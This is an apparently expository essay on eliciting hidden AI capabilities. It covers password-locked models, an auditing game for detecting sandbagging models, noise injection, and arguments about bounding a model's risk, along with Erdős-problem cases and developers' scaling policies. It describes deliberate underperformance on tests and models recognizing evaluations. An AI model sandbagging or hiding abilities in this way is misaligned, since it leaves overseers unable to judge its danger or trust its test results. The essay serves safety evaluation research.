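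The audit also found passes that overstated a model's ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the problem didn't call for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it, so the model had evidently seen the later code in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some official solutions.

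False passes barely weaken the evidence from a failure, but they greatly weaken the evidence from a pass. If 10% of the models that lack the ability passed anyway, the chance that a model has the ability after failing would rise from 15% to 16% in the opening example. The chance after passing would fall from 100% to 72%.

### Abilities that researchers hid themselves

Few natural examples of hidden abilities are known, so it is hard to measure how often a method finds them. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made their own examples in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a capable model to answer well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the answers of a much weaker model. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The training also included wrong passwords, such as "Fluffy rugs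 are the best", so that only the right one would work.

The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password, and compared the result with what the password unlocked. The locked models had about 7 billion weights and came from the DeepSeek and Mistral families. In most experiments, the weak model was Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion weights.

The four main tasks were writing code, solving competition math problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Fine-tuning on correct answers from another source, such as GPT-4, worked well. On tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because one letter contains much less information than a whole solution. On explaining mistakes in code,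 the model improved quickly but never reached the level it had with the password.

The ability also came back on problems unlike the ones in the examples. When the researchers locked each of several subjects with a different password, examples from one subject usually unlocked the others too.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models surpassed Llama but often stayed well below their real level, no matter how many answers they trained on. This is a problem when testing a model that is better than every available teacher. The researchers point to Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

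If there are no good examples but someone can recognize a correct answer, reinforcement learning is an alternative. It recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining mistakes. It did worse on math because a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never solves a math problem, leaving hardly any successes to reinforce. When the locked model wrote random tokens instead, there were no successes to reinforce.

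*The Elicitation Game* reports the same pattern. In its most resistant models, fine-tuning recovered the code-writing ability but prompting did not. These results put the sensitivity of fine-tuning on good examples close to 100% for abilities hidden this way, and the sensitivity of ordinary prompting far lower.

### An audit of five models

A tester normally doesn't know whether there is a hidden capability to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this situation with two teams from AISI, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model might do it to appear less dangerous than it is, or a developer might train a model to do it, much as Volkswagen designed cars to hide their emissions.

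One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama that imitated the 8-billion-weight Llama unless given a password. Cedar did this on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were not sandbagging, but two of them had odd habits such as using double negatives or suddenly switching languages. The second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

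After up to 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal signals, the testers classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and declared only Cedar fit for release. One of the suspects, Yew, was an exact copy of the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing. The testers already thought deceit was likely and took Yew for a larger model, so they judged its ordinary mistakes too stupid to be genuine and treated them as evidence of deceit.

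The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and raised its score to two out of five. After the game, both teams worked out what each method could have achieved.

| Method | Effect on Cedar and Oak |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | Small, erratic gains, which honest models often matched |
| Random noise added to the weights | Accuracy up by about 9% of its original value, against 4% on tasks where the models hid nothing |
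| Training to stop refusing requests | No gain |
| Training on one correct solution to a different task | Large gains for Cedar from most tasks, almost none for Oak |
| Training on one correct solution to the same task | Both models did better than with the password |

The idea of adding noise comes from *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024). Noise makes most models worse, but it can disrupt whatever causes a sandbagging model to underperform. The effect is much stronger in models that have been prompted to sandbag, whose accuracy typically doubles.

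Training against refusals had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues suspect those studies used training examples much closer to the abilities they tested.

A single solution to the right task thus exposed both models. The testers had correctly suspected Oak in the first round, but they dropped the suspicion after training on other tasks did not improve its hacking. They ran out of time to train it on a solved hacking challenge. Two successes out of two are also weak evidence that the method is reliable, since a method with a sensitivity of 60% would produce that result 36% of the time.

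The training also taught some models abilities they had not been hiding. Oak improved by about 35 points on the hacking challenges, although the password raised its score by only 13. An honest model gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and the model only had to copy the winning moves. A tester who mistook this teaching for the discovery of hidden ability would overestimate what the model could do beforehand.

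Knowing why a model first scored low matters less for a threat assessment than for catching deliberate underperformance. An assessor wants to know how dangerous the model could become in someone's hands, and can use its score after training without knowing whether the earlier score was low because of sandbagging or poor elicitation. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tested task to remove possible sandbagging, even though developers can't yet detect it reliably.

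### Whether hidden abilities resemble undiscovered ones

A password-locked model and GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 both gave poor answers to ordinary questions, even though each had the ability in its weights. Both did much better after someone supplied a few good examples.

But locked abilities may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. The locking itself taught Greenblatt and colleagues' models to give good answers whenever the password appeared, usually by imitating a version fine-tuned for the task, so those answers may have been unusually easy to bring out. The lock is also probably a simple switch that checks for a password, while natural causes can be more complicated. For example, one earlier study found that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. On two of the four tasks, the locked models even improved slightly after training on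 a few of the weak model's *bad* answers, which suggests that the lock was easy to break.

The researchers also trained very small networks, with 18 million weights, that were locked from the start, to check whether locking a finished model makes the lock superficial. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples. That is still a small number, but the task was only to apply simple functions to a few digits, and the result may be weak evidence about large models.

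Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that their results are less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate ones. Taylor and colleagues worry instead that a model that sandbags for its own reasons could be harder to unlock than one with a password, though it might also be easier to catch if it had to plan the deception in its written reasoning. So the experiments probably overestimate how often fine-tuning reveals both kinds of hidden ability, but nobody knows by how much.

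Password-locked models also leave out a whole class of undiscovered abilities, because they hide only what a prompt can unlock. In the Larch example, the July scaffold let the model run code and review its mistakes, which no password would have done. A tester who recovers everything from a locked model with a single demonstration still has no evidence about what the same model could do with better tools or a hundred times as many tokens.

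The natural cases we know of are also a biased sample. Somebody had to find them, so they will tend to be abilities that a clever prompt or a few examples can elicit.

### From a score to an upper limit

A test score is only a lower limit on a model's ability, so a developer who wants to release the model needs to argue for an upper limit. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sets out what that argument has to assume. It distinguishes two things a developer may want to limit: what people could do with a model and what the model might do by itself.

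In the first case, the developer hires a team to misuse the model in a controlled setting and argues that the team has at least as much labor and skill as the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber and outmatch the lone terrorists who might try the same thing, but they don't outmatch everyone who could download a model and work on it for years. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the exercise whenever scaffolds or training methods improve, and react if the result is worse. Once the weights are public, the developer can still repeat the exercise but can't take the model back.

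The second case concerns whether the model might do something in real use that it did not do in the test. Comparing staff cannot settle this, because the model may be holding back, deliberately or from habit. Redwood Research examines two ways to argue that it isn't.

One argument relies on prompting a version of the model that its developer has trained to comply with every request. The developer must first list the reasons such a model might underperform, including sandbagging, leftover reluctance to do harm, and a habit of imitating humans where another approach would work better. The next premise is that the compliance training has removed most of these causes. That is plausible for behavior that shows up across many tasks, such as reluctance, since it will have come up during training. The last premise is that any remaining causes are unlikely, which is difficult to establish for sandbagging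 because a model could limit it to the few tests that matter most.

The essay offers three kinds of evidence for this last premise: the model cannot plan such a thing, its scores fit the trend from smaller models, and it fails more often on hard problems than on easy ones, as models normally do. The first is weaker now than when the essay was written. The essay judged that models of its time were barely approaching this kind of reasoning, but by December 2025 Taylor and colleagues could cite studies in which leading models recognized tests, behaved differently in them and adjusted their performance to match a weaker system. Cedar undermines the third, because it copied a real, smaller model and so made the same kinds of mistakes.

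Redwood Research also says that ordinary training is likely to correct a model that sandbags on many tasks, and that sandbagging on only a few makes the gap easier to notice. The two locked models in the audit behaved roughly this way. Training on almost any task restored Cedar's performance on the others. Oak resisted this kind of training, but its weakness at hacking had made the testers suspicious in the first round.

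The other argument relies on fine-tuning the model for the very ability in question. It also has three premises.

1. If the model underperforms on the tasks in the final test, it also does so on the tasks used for training.
2. Underperforming costs the model something in training, in the form of a lower reward or a larger error.
3. Where it costs something, training removes it.

The first premise can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the rest. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is not among the five used for training. Training on the other tasks may not fix the underperformance, as with Oak, whose hacking did not improve with solutions to other tasks.

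The second premise requires a good enough teacher or judge. Human experts can spend a week on a solution that a model writes in five minutes, which gives them some advantage over models slightly better than they are. But the best approach for a model may not be what a person would demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so training a model to copy the experts could make it worse. Greenblatt and colleagues' results with Llama's answers show how a poor teacher affects the estimate.

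Of the premises, the third has the best support from locked models. Redwood Research suggests that it should hold more widely, because "don't hold back" is simple to learn and should take few examples, just as removing refusals does. The premise may fail if good examples are too expensive to produce in sufficient numbers, or if training can't easily reach the ability. For instance, a model might learn a job over a month by building on its own notes, while its developer has no practical way to train on month-long tasks. A model might also resist training meant to reveal its abilities, a possibility that Taylor and colleagues raise but did not test.

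An assessor can use these premises to roughly estimate the test's sensitivity. If the assessor gives each of the three an 85% chance of holding and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is 61%, about the same as the 60% at the start of this section. Someone who finds each premise convincing could therefore still see a 15% chance that the ability is there. To get that down to 4%, the assessor would need to be about 97% sure of each premise.

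## Whether a level is reached when the ability exists or when it is shown

In the invented Larch example, the developer wrote that the model reaches the threshold if it *can* complete at least 50 of the 100 jobs. Training ended in January, customers got access in March, an outside team used the model to complete 55 jobs in July, and the developer confirmed the result in October. When Larch reached the threshold depends on what "can" means.

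The *existence* answer is that a model reaches a level as soon as its weights contain the latent capability. The *demonstration* answer is that it reaches the level when someone records the required performance under stated conditions. The *reachability* answer is that it reaches the level when a named actor could get that performance with a stated amount of effort, money and time.

| Answer | What has to be true | Date for Larch |
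|---|---|---|
| Existence | The final weights contain the ability | January |
| Demonstration | Someone has recorded at least 50 completed jobs | July |
| Reachability, developer's staff with two weeks | The scaffold needs only well-known parts | January |
| Reachability, outside team with two weeks | The scaffold needs only well-known parts | March |
| Reachability, outside team with two weeks | The scaffold relies on an idea published in June | June |

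October is the right date only if a demonstration doesn't count until the developer has repeated it. A level that takes two weeks of work is within reach on the day a team gets access, so each reachability date is the day that team could have started.

### The case for each answer

Nothing in Larch's weights changed between January and July. If a thief had copied them in February, the thief could later have done everything the outside team did. Supporters of the existence answer think of capabilities the way we think of a bridge with a cracked beam, which is unsafe before an inspector finds the crack. Philosophers call properties such as fragility and solubility *dispositions*. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats abilities as related to dispositions but distinct from them, so the comparison doesn't settle when a level is reached.

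The case for requiring a demonstration is that when a threshold triggers expensive safeguards, the developer, the regulator and the public must all be able to tell whether the model has crossed it. They can examine a recorded test, repeat it and argue about its settings, but they can't do this with an ability that nobody has shown.

A careful version of this answer requires more than one success. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper about using test failures to choose new training data, defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions. By that definition, a single failure or lucky pass doesn't settle whether the model has the capability.

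Supporters of the reachability answer point out that a threat assessment is about what people could do with a model. An ability that would take a billion dollars to bring out doesn't help a criminal with a thousand, but one that a criminal could bring out in a weekend is dangerous even if no tester has tried to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a related definition, based on a model's chance of solving a task within a limited amount of computation. A task counts as impossible if that chance is below a lower cutoff and as reliably solvable if it is above an upper one. Tasks in between are at the frontier of what the model can learn.

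Changing the budget can move a task from one group to another. If Larch completes a certain job in 5% of attempts and a test can identify a correct result, 14 independent attempts are enough to raise the chance of at least one success above an upper cutoff of 50%. But this definition covers only computation, not who would have to think of the right scaffold.

### Objections and replies

Saying that a level is reached when the ability exists risks counting nearly every model as having reached it. A network with random weights would learn to do the 100 jobs if someone put it through all of Larch's training, but nobody would say that it can already do them. Even with fixed weights, almost any model would pass if its prompt contained the finished code for every job.

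Defenders of the existence answer reply by limiting the effort allowed. They might permit no more than 1% of the original training compute and exclude any prompt that contains information about the solutions. Larch would still qualify in January, because the July scaffold needed no training. The exact limit is arbitrary, as most thresholds are. A harder problem is that "effort" can mean the work of using the right method or the work of finding it. Under the existence answer, only the work of using it counts, so the date is January even if the scaffold relies on an idea from June. Anyone who also counts the work of finding the method is giving the reachability answer.

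Critics object that counting a level as reached only when the ability is shown makes a model's danger depend on its testers' skill. Under this rule, Larch would have reached the level five months earlier, with the same weights, if the developer had hired the outside team in February. The rule also rewards weak testing, since a company that never builds a good scaffold can keep its models below the threshold for longer.

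Defenders of requiring a demonstration reply that only shown abilities can be checked. If a regulator could declare a level reached without one, the developer would have no way to contest the decision. A rule can also set a minimum standard of elicitation, which removes much of the reward for testing badly. These are good reasons to make demonstration the trigger for legal duties but weak reasons to use it as a measure of danger, because someone who wanted to misuse Larch in May didn't have to wait for the July result.

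Judging whether a level is reachable requires predicting what methods other people will come up with. In February, an assessor would have had to guess whether anyone outside the company would think of the scaffold. Developers sometimes avoid the guess by treating a level as reached when they can't rule it out. A more direct approach is to specify who would be trying to elicit the ability and on what budget. The developer could then hire ten teams of three, give each team two weeks, and call the level reachable if at least half succeed.

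Even then, the answer depends on which actor the assessor chooses. If three of the ten teams succeed, a typical team can't reach the level by this standard. But if ten such teams, each with a 30% chance of success, work independently on Larch after its release, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. An assessor worried about one particular group should ask about a typical team, while one worried that anyone might succeed and publish the method should ask about everyone with access. Teams hired in February also know only February's methods, so their results are weak evidence of what a June idea would make possible.

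For a threat assessment, the date when people could first elicit an ability is more useful than the date when it first existed or was first demonstrated, because threats depend on what people can do. Most of the evidence about when an ability could be elicited comes from demonstrations. That date can't be earlier than when a model's weights first contained the ability.

### What it means for a model to have an ability

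Philosophers have long argued about the word "can". A pianist stranded on an island without a piano can play in the sense of having the *general ability*, but can't play *in those circumstances*. Larch was in a similar position in April if its customers had only plain harnesses. On the existence answer, "reached" refers to the general ability, and on the reachability answer it refers to an ability in someone's circumstances.

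Suppose a developer puts a perfect filter between a model and its customers, so that no instructions for making a weapon ever get through. The model can still write those instructions, and a thief who copied the weights would have the model without the filter. The developer should therefore consider the model's general ability when deciding how well to guard the weights, and the filtered product when deciding what customers may use.

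Linguists and psychologists draw a related distinction between *competence*, what someone knows how to do, and *performance*, what they do on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the language. The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should take this distinction into account, because a gap in performance can come from constraints unrelated to competence. The same applies to comparisons between models. If one model needs worked examples and another does better without them, giving both the same prompt understates the competence of one of them, even though the test looks fair.

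Performance can also overstate competence. Suppose that 10 of the 55 jobs Larch completed in July came from public projects whose finished code it had seen in training. Larch would then have worked out only 45 jobs itself, which is below the threshold. A date based on demonstration can therefore be too early as well as too late.

A long-standing proposal, the *conditional analysis*, is that a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. It is unclear whether a language model tries to do anything, so some philosophers have adapted the proposal by asking whether the best explanation of an output is that it is directed at the task. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "12" to everything and then asks for 7 + 5. The model's answer, "12", is correct, but it stays the same if the user changes the 7 to an 8, so the model wasn't adding. A model that is adding should change its answer when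 the numbers change and keep it when only the wording changes.

On the adapted account, a model can do a task if there is some setup in which its outputs directed at the task reliably succeed across a range of examples. This fits the view that a level is reached when the ability exists, because the prompt, sampling settings and tools are conditions for showing an ability, not part of it. The account also excludes a model that copies all the finished code from its prompt, because it isn't doing the software jobs, just as a model that always writes "12" isn't adding.

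The account has trouble with refusals. Suppose training has made a model refuse so thoroughly that no prompt gets it to attempt a cyberattack. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can carry one out. Philosophers have met the same problem with people, and one solution is to require that the attempt be practically available. For a language model, this could mean having a reasonable chance of producing such an attempt. The view that a level is reached when the ability exists then also needs some standard for which attempts are available to the model.

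Fine-tuning might lead the model to attempt the task again, but on this account the fine-tuned version is a different model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the original.

### The unit distance conjecture

A mathematical result from May 2026 raised the same questions about a real model. The result concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Large square grids give about 2n pairs. In 1946, Paul Erdős found that a rescaled grid gives slightly more, about n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The extra part of the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this.

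OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI said it had been testing the model, a general-purpose reasoning model without a scaffold for searching through proof strategies, on a collection of Erdős's problems.

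Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues report that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then improved the explanation using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, lists four conditions a person would have had to meet to find the proof, and few people met them all: spending a lot of time on the problem, trying seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, being willing to generalize Erdős's grid, and knowing an advanced part of number theory well.

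Soon afterwards, the mathematician Xiao Ma reportedly got GPT-5.5 Pro, which any paying customer could use, to produce the same result. If a level is reached when the ability exists, and the public model already had the ability, the level was reached when OpenAI finished training that model, and the May announcement only showed that a newer model could do it too.

### What GPT-5.5 Pro was told

The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, describes the hints. By Hoel's account, which is based on the session's transcript, the model was told that someone had already disproved the conjecture, then asked to come up with a few profound ideas and expand on one. Hoel calls this a minimal set of prompts that a program could easily supply. He also concedes that not everything about Ma's result is known. A transcript of one successful session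 can't show how many others failed.

Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, with an allowance for the time the expert would still need. His first hint for this proof, "Look for a counterexample", contains no number theory but may help a great deal. It could be written as a single bit, since the only alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers counts it as more because the answer was so surprising. He had thought a little about the problem himself, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

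A mathematician who gives the conjecture a 5% chance of being false would gain log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, from a hint that it is false. If the mathematician had been dividing time between proving and disproving it according to that belief, the hint would lead to 20 times as much work on disproving it.

The hint matters less to someone who can run a model cheaply, because telling the model in one session that the conjecture is true and in another that it is false only doubles the cost. The conjecture was on a list of ten important Erdős problems that Bloom had published on 16 April. By trying five ideas under each assumption for every problem, someone could have covered the whole list in 100 sessions without knowing any of the answers. They would still have needed an expert or a reliable checking program to pick out a correct proof from many pages of plausible but wrong ones.

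Ma may also have given a hint by choosing which idea to expand. If he knew that the published proof used number theory and chose the idea that looked most like it, he did part of the work. Pursuing every idea in turn, as Hoel proposes, would avoid this problem.

### Why a later reproduction is weak evidence

People who repeat a result after its publication know that it is true and that their effort will probably succeed. A model with web access might find the proof online, where OpenAI had posted it. The company might also have updated the model behind the product's name since then. Users who fail have little reason to announce it, so the public mostly hears about successes.

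A reproduction also has to prove the same theorem. Morrison's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* gives the original conjecture as the claim that, for some fixed C, the number of pairs never exceeds n^(1 + C/log log n) once n is large. A one-page argument by L. Alpöge refutes this form of the conjecture by showing that no fixed C works. Its formally checked version is listed on Reservoir, a directory of software for the proof-checking language Lean. The argument leaves open whether the extra part of the exponent still shrinks to zero, but more slowly. Both this argument and OpenAI's result could be described as disproving Erdős's conjecture, but OpenAI's is much stronger because it rules out this slower shrinking for the best arrangements.

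A fair control would use weights that OpenAI had fixed before 20 May, with no web access. It would give the older model and the unreleased one the same token budget, run each many times and report every run. Graders who didn't know which model wrote a proof would check it against the full theorem. The hints could vary as follows.

| What the model is told | What the runs measure |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | How often it succeeds unaided |
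| The conjecture is false | How much the hint adds |
| The conjecture is true | How far a wrong hint misleads it |
| A different, true conjecture is false | How often it invents a disproof |

One or two runs wouldn't be enough. If the older model failed 150 times on the bare problem, the testers could be about 95% confident that its success rate was below 2%. Even then, someone with a large budget and a good way of checking attempts might still be able to get the proof from it.

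The testers should also choose the problems before they know which ones the new model can solve. Suppose two equally good models each attempt 500 problems once, with a 1% chance of solving each problem. Each model will solve about five. But if testers then give the second model one attempt at each of the five problems the first model solved, it will fail all five about 95% of the time and look much weaker than the first, even though the two are equally good.

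The best problems for such a test are ones that nobody has solved. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes an earlier case that comes close to this, in which an amateur mathematician, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of another open Erdős problem and got a solution. Nobody could have leaked the answer in the prompt. Gowers had also used GPT-5.5 Pro to improve a known bound in number theory. According to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*, he wrote on his blog that the model took less than two hours and that he did nothing clever with the prompts.

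These cases make it plausible that GPT-5.5 Pro could have disproved the unit distance conjecture for someone willing to assume Erdős was wrong. But they concern different problems, so they don't show how often it would have succeeded.

### Hoel's argument and the replies

Hoel mainly objects that OpenAI's announcement lacked controls. The company implied that its new model was a step up in ability, but the success could also have come from searching through many problems, from an unusually easy problem or from better elicitation. On the most skeptical reading, the new model differs from GPT-5.5 only in not needing to be told that the conjecture is false. Hoel compares this hint to the magic feather in the film *Dumbo*, which the elephant believes he needs in order to fly. He adds that nobody knows which earlier version would have been the first to succeed with the right hints.

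Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that what matters is that the new model makes such discoveries easier, as Hoel paraphrases him. The new model can make them easier even if the older one already had the ability. Suppose each attempt costs $20, and the older model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts while the newer one succeeds once in ten. The expected cost of a proof falls from $20,000 to $200, not counting what an expert would charge to check the failures. A department that would never have spent $20,000 on a proof might try the $200 search on dozens of problems. On the reachability answer, that is a real change in what the department can do.

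Not needing the hint also matters more than the comparison with Dumbo suggests. When a problem is still open, nobody knows which way the answer goes, so nobody can reliably give the model that hint. A user can try both directions, but the model then has to work just as hard in the wrong one, and someone has to sort the results. OpenAI did measure how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation, but only after it had the proof. Those measurements help to compare how much computation the models need, but the problem had already been selected because the new model could solve it.

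Hoel is right that a first success doesn't establish when an ability arose. His argument that the reproduction shows the older model needed only a hint is weaker, because measuring how much the hint helped would require a control.

### Whether the ability belongs to the model or the system

Anthropic employees then reported that their company's Claude Mythos could also solve the problem. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, they gave the problem to several isolated copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which developed possible approaches. One copy summarized these and passed them to further copies, which worked on them independently. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's.

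It is hard to say how much of this success is due to Mythos and how much to the arrangement. It is similarly hard to divide the credit for GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, which depended heavily on the harness. There may be no single right division, as a hypothetical set of scores shows.

| | Plain harness | Elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5% | 10% |
| Newer model | 20% | 60% |

The elaborate harness adds 5 points to the older model and 40 to the newer one. Replacing the model adds 15 points with the plain harness and 50 with the elaborate one. Most of the gain comes from using the newer model and the elaborate harness together, so no definite share of it belongs to the model alone.

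A more useful question is where the task-specific knowledge came from. If a programmer had written the key steps of the proof into the harness, the proof would be the programmer's. The harness around Mythos, as described, divided up the work and passed on summaries but contained no number theory, so the mathematical ideas must have come from the model. Running a weaker model in the same harness would be a good check. If it made no progress, the harness alone couldn't explain the success.

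Some philosophers treat the boundary between a model and its test conditions as a convention. Whatever stays the same in every test can count as part of the model, and whatever testers vary is a test condition. On this view, an elaborate scaffold that always accompanies the weights may amount to a new model. That is reasonable for a product whose customers can't change the scaffold, but it would be a mistake for weights that anyone can download, because an attacker can replace the scaffold with a better one.

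The effect of even a short piece of encouragement can come from the prompt, the harness or the model's weights. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI got GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture by telling it not to give up. That sentence is a prompt if a user types it, and part of the harness if a program adds it to every request. If further training makes the model equally persistent without the sentence, the persistence is in the weights. The user might get the same proof in all three cases.

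A policy must therefore specify which combination its threshold applies to. Larch's developer required the model to complete the jobs "without help". If that means without human help, the July result counts. If a scaffold written by another company also counts as help, Larch hadn't reached the threshold even in October, although anyone with the scaffold could already use Larch to do the work.

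## How developers' and regulators' thresholds allow for abilities not yet shown

Safety policies differ in how much they allow for undiscovered abilities. Some count any ability a realistic attacker could draw out of a model, while others leave the developer to argue each case. Several require a developer to add safeguards when it can't show that a model is below a capability threshold, even if no test has shown that the model exceeds it.

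### Anthropic's 1% rule and sixfold margin

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September. A model belonged at the third level, ASL-3, if access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. An ability counted if the model already had it or would gain it through further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. That work could include fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and prompting, using the best techniques Anthropic knew at the time.

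This is a reachability definition with a fixed budget. If Larch, the invented model, cost $50 million to train, its developer would have to count any ability that could be brought out with less than $500,000 of further work. The July scaffold probably falls within that budget. The definition includes the words "at the time", so if the scaffold relied on an idea from June, Larch would have been below the level in February and above it from June, with the same weights.

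Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not lower its level. Anthropic thought a thief could almost certainly remove such training within the 1% budget, so it wanted the level to describe the model's underlying knowledge and abilities. It planned to test the refusals separately, by having leading experts try to get dangerous help from the product with its safeguards on. Anthropic would release an ASL-3 model only if the experts failed.

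Anthropic measured its safety margin in *effective compute*, roughly the training compute needed to reach the same ability without better techniques. It aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the level of concern. It planned to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

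A model that just misses the trigger in one test has a sixfold margin of effective compute below the level of concern. If its effective compute then grows fourfold before the next test, the margin shrinks to 6/4, or 1.5, which leaves little room for methods discovered later. Even without further training, a new technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would use up most of the sixfold margin, and one with a gain of 20 would take the model to more than three times the level of concern. Davidson and colleagues found gains of both sizes, but Anthropic's tests were supposed to include the techniques it already knew.

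Poor elicitation in the test itself can also use up a margin. Meta originally ran models on its hacking benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, with no special elicitation. Google's researchers raised the score on one class of its problems from 5% to 100% with the Naptime scaffold. A developer relying on the original score would have needed a margin of 95 percentage points.

The 2023 policy also covered abilities recognized in hindsight. If Anthropic learned that a released model could pass the tests after all, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Because of the margin, Anthropic expected that it usually wouldn't need to withdraw the model. Under this policy, Larch's developer would have had to restrict the model and check existing uses in October, or in July if it accepted the outside team's result.

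### From fixed numbers to arguments

Anthropic dropped both the 1% and the factor of six in October 2024. According to the change log in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because specific methods go out of date and the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise margin. It also lengthened the interval between routine tests from three months to six, because frequent tests had been taking its teams' time away from thorough ones.

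In place of the earlier numbers, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, required Anthropic to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The policy counted techniques as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use them without confidential information or a large custom computing setup. The argument also had to allow for the possibility that, in the months after testing, someone might steal the model or improve it through Anthropic's fine-tuning products.

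Anthropic's researchers had to test model versions that lacked safety training and consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. They also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next full round of tests. Anthropic conceded that estimating such improvements was very difficult.

Anthropic still called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in elicitation. It used calendar time for the second threshold because it had no better measure of how much elicitation had improved. The rule could also apply to existing models, so a change in the available elicitation methods could lead to another test of a model whose weights were unchanged.

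Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced most of this procedure in February 2026. Anthropic wrote that it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, and it publishes its own reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months. The news article *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* links the change to growing uncertainty about when a system reaches a dangerous level. Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 sets an elicitation budget or a numerical margin.

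On novel chemical and biological weapons, version 3.4, which took effect in July, is more exact about who would be using the model. In February, the threshold covered a model that could significantly help threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. By July, it covered a model that could take the place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, for a well-resourced team. Anthropic's example of such a team is a program with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities. (Its threshold for AI-driven research speed depends on the pace of progress as well as on what a model can do.)

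Newer versions of Anthropic's policy allow a slower response to a discovery about an old model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new scaffold for a model already on sale doesn't trigger one. Anthropic could therefore wait up to six months, until its next regular report, to cover what the scaffold revealed. Under the 2023 policy, it would have had to stop taking new customers.

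### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model needs safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical.

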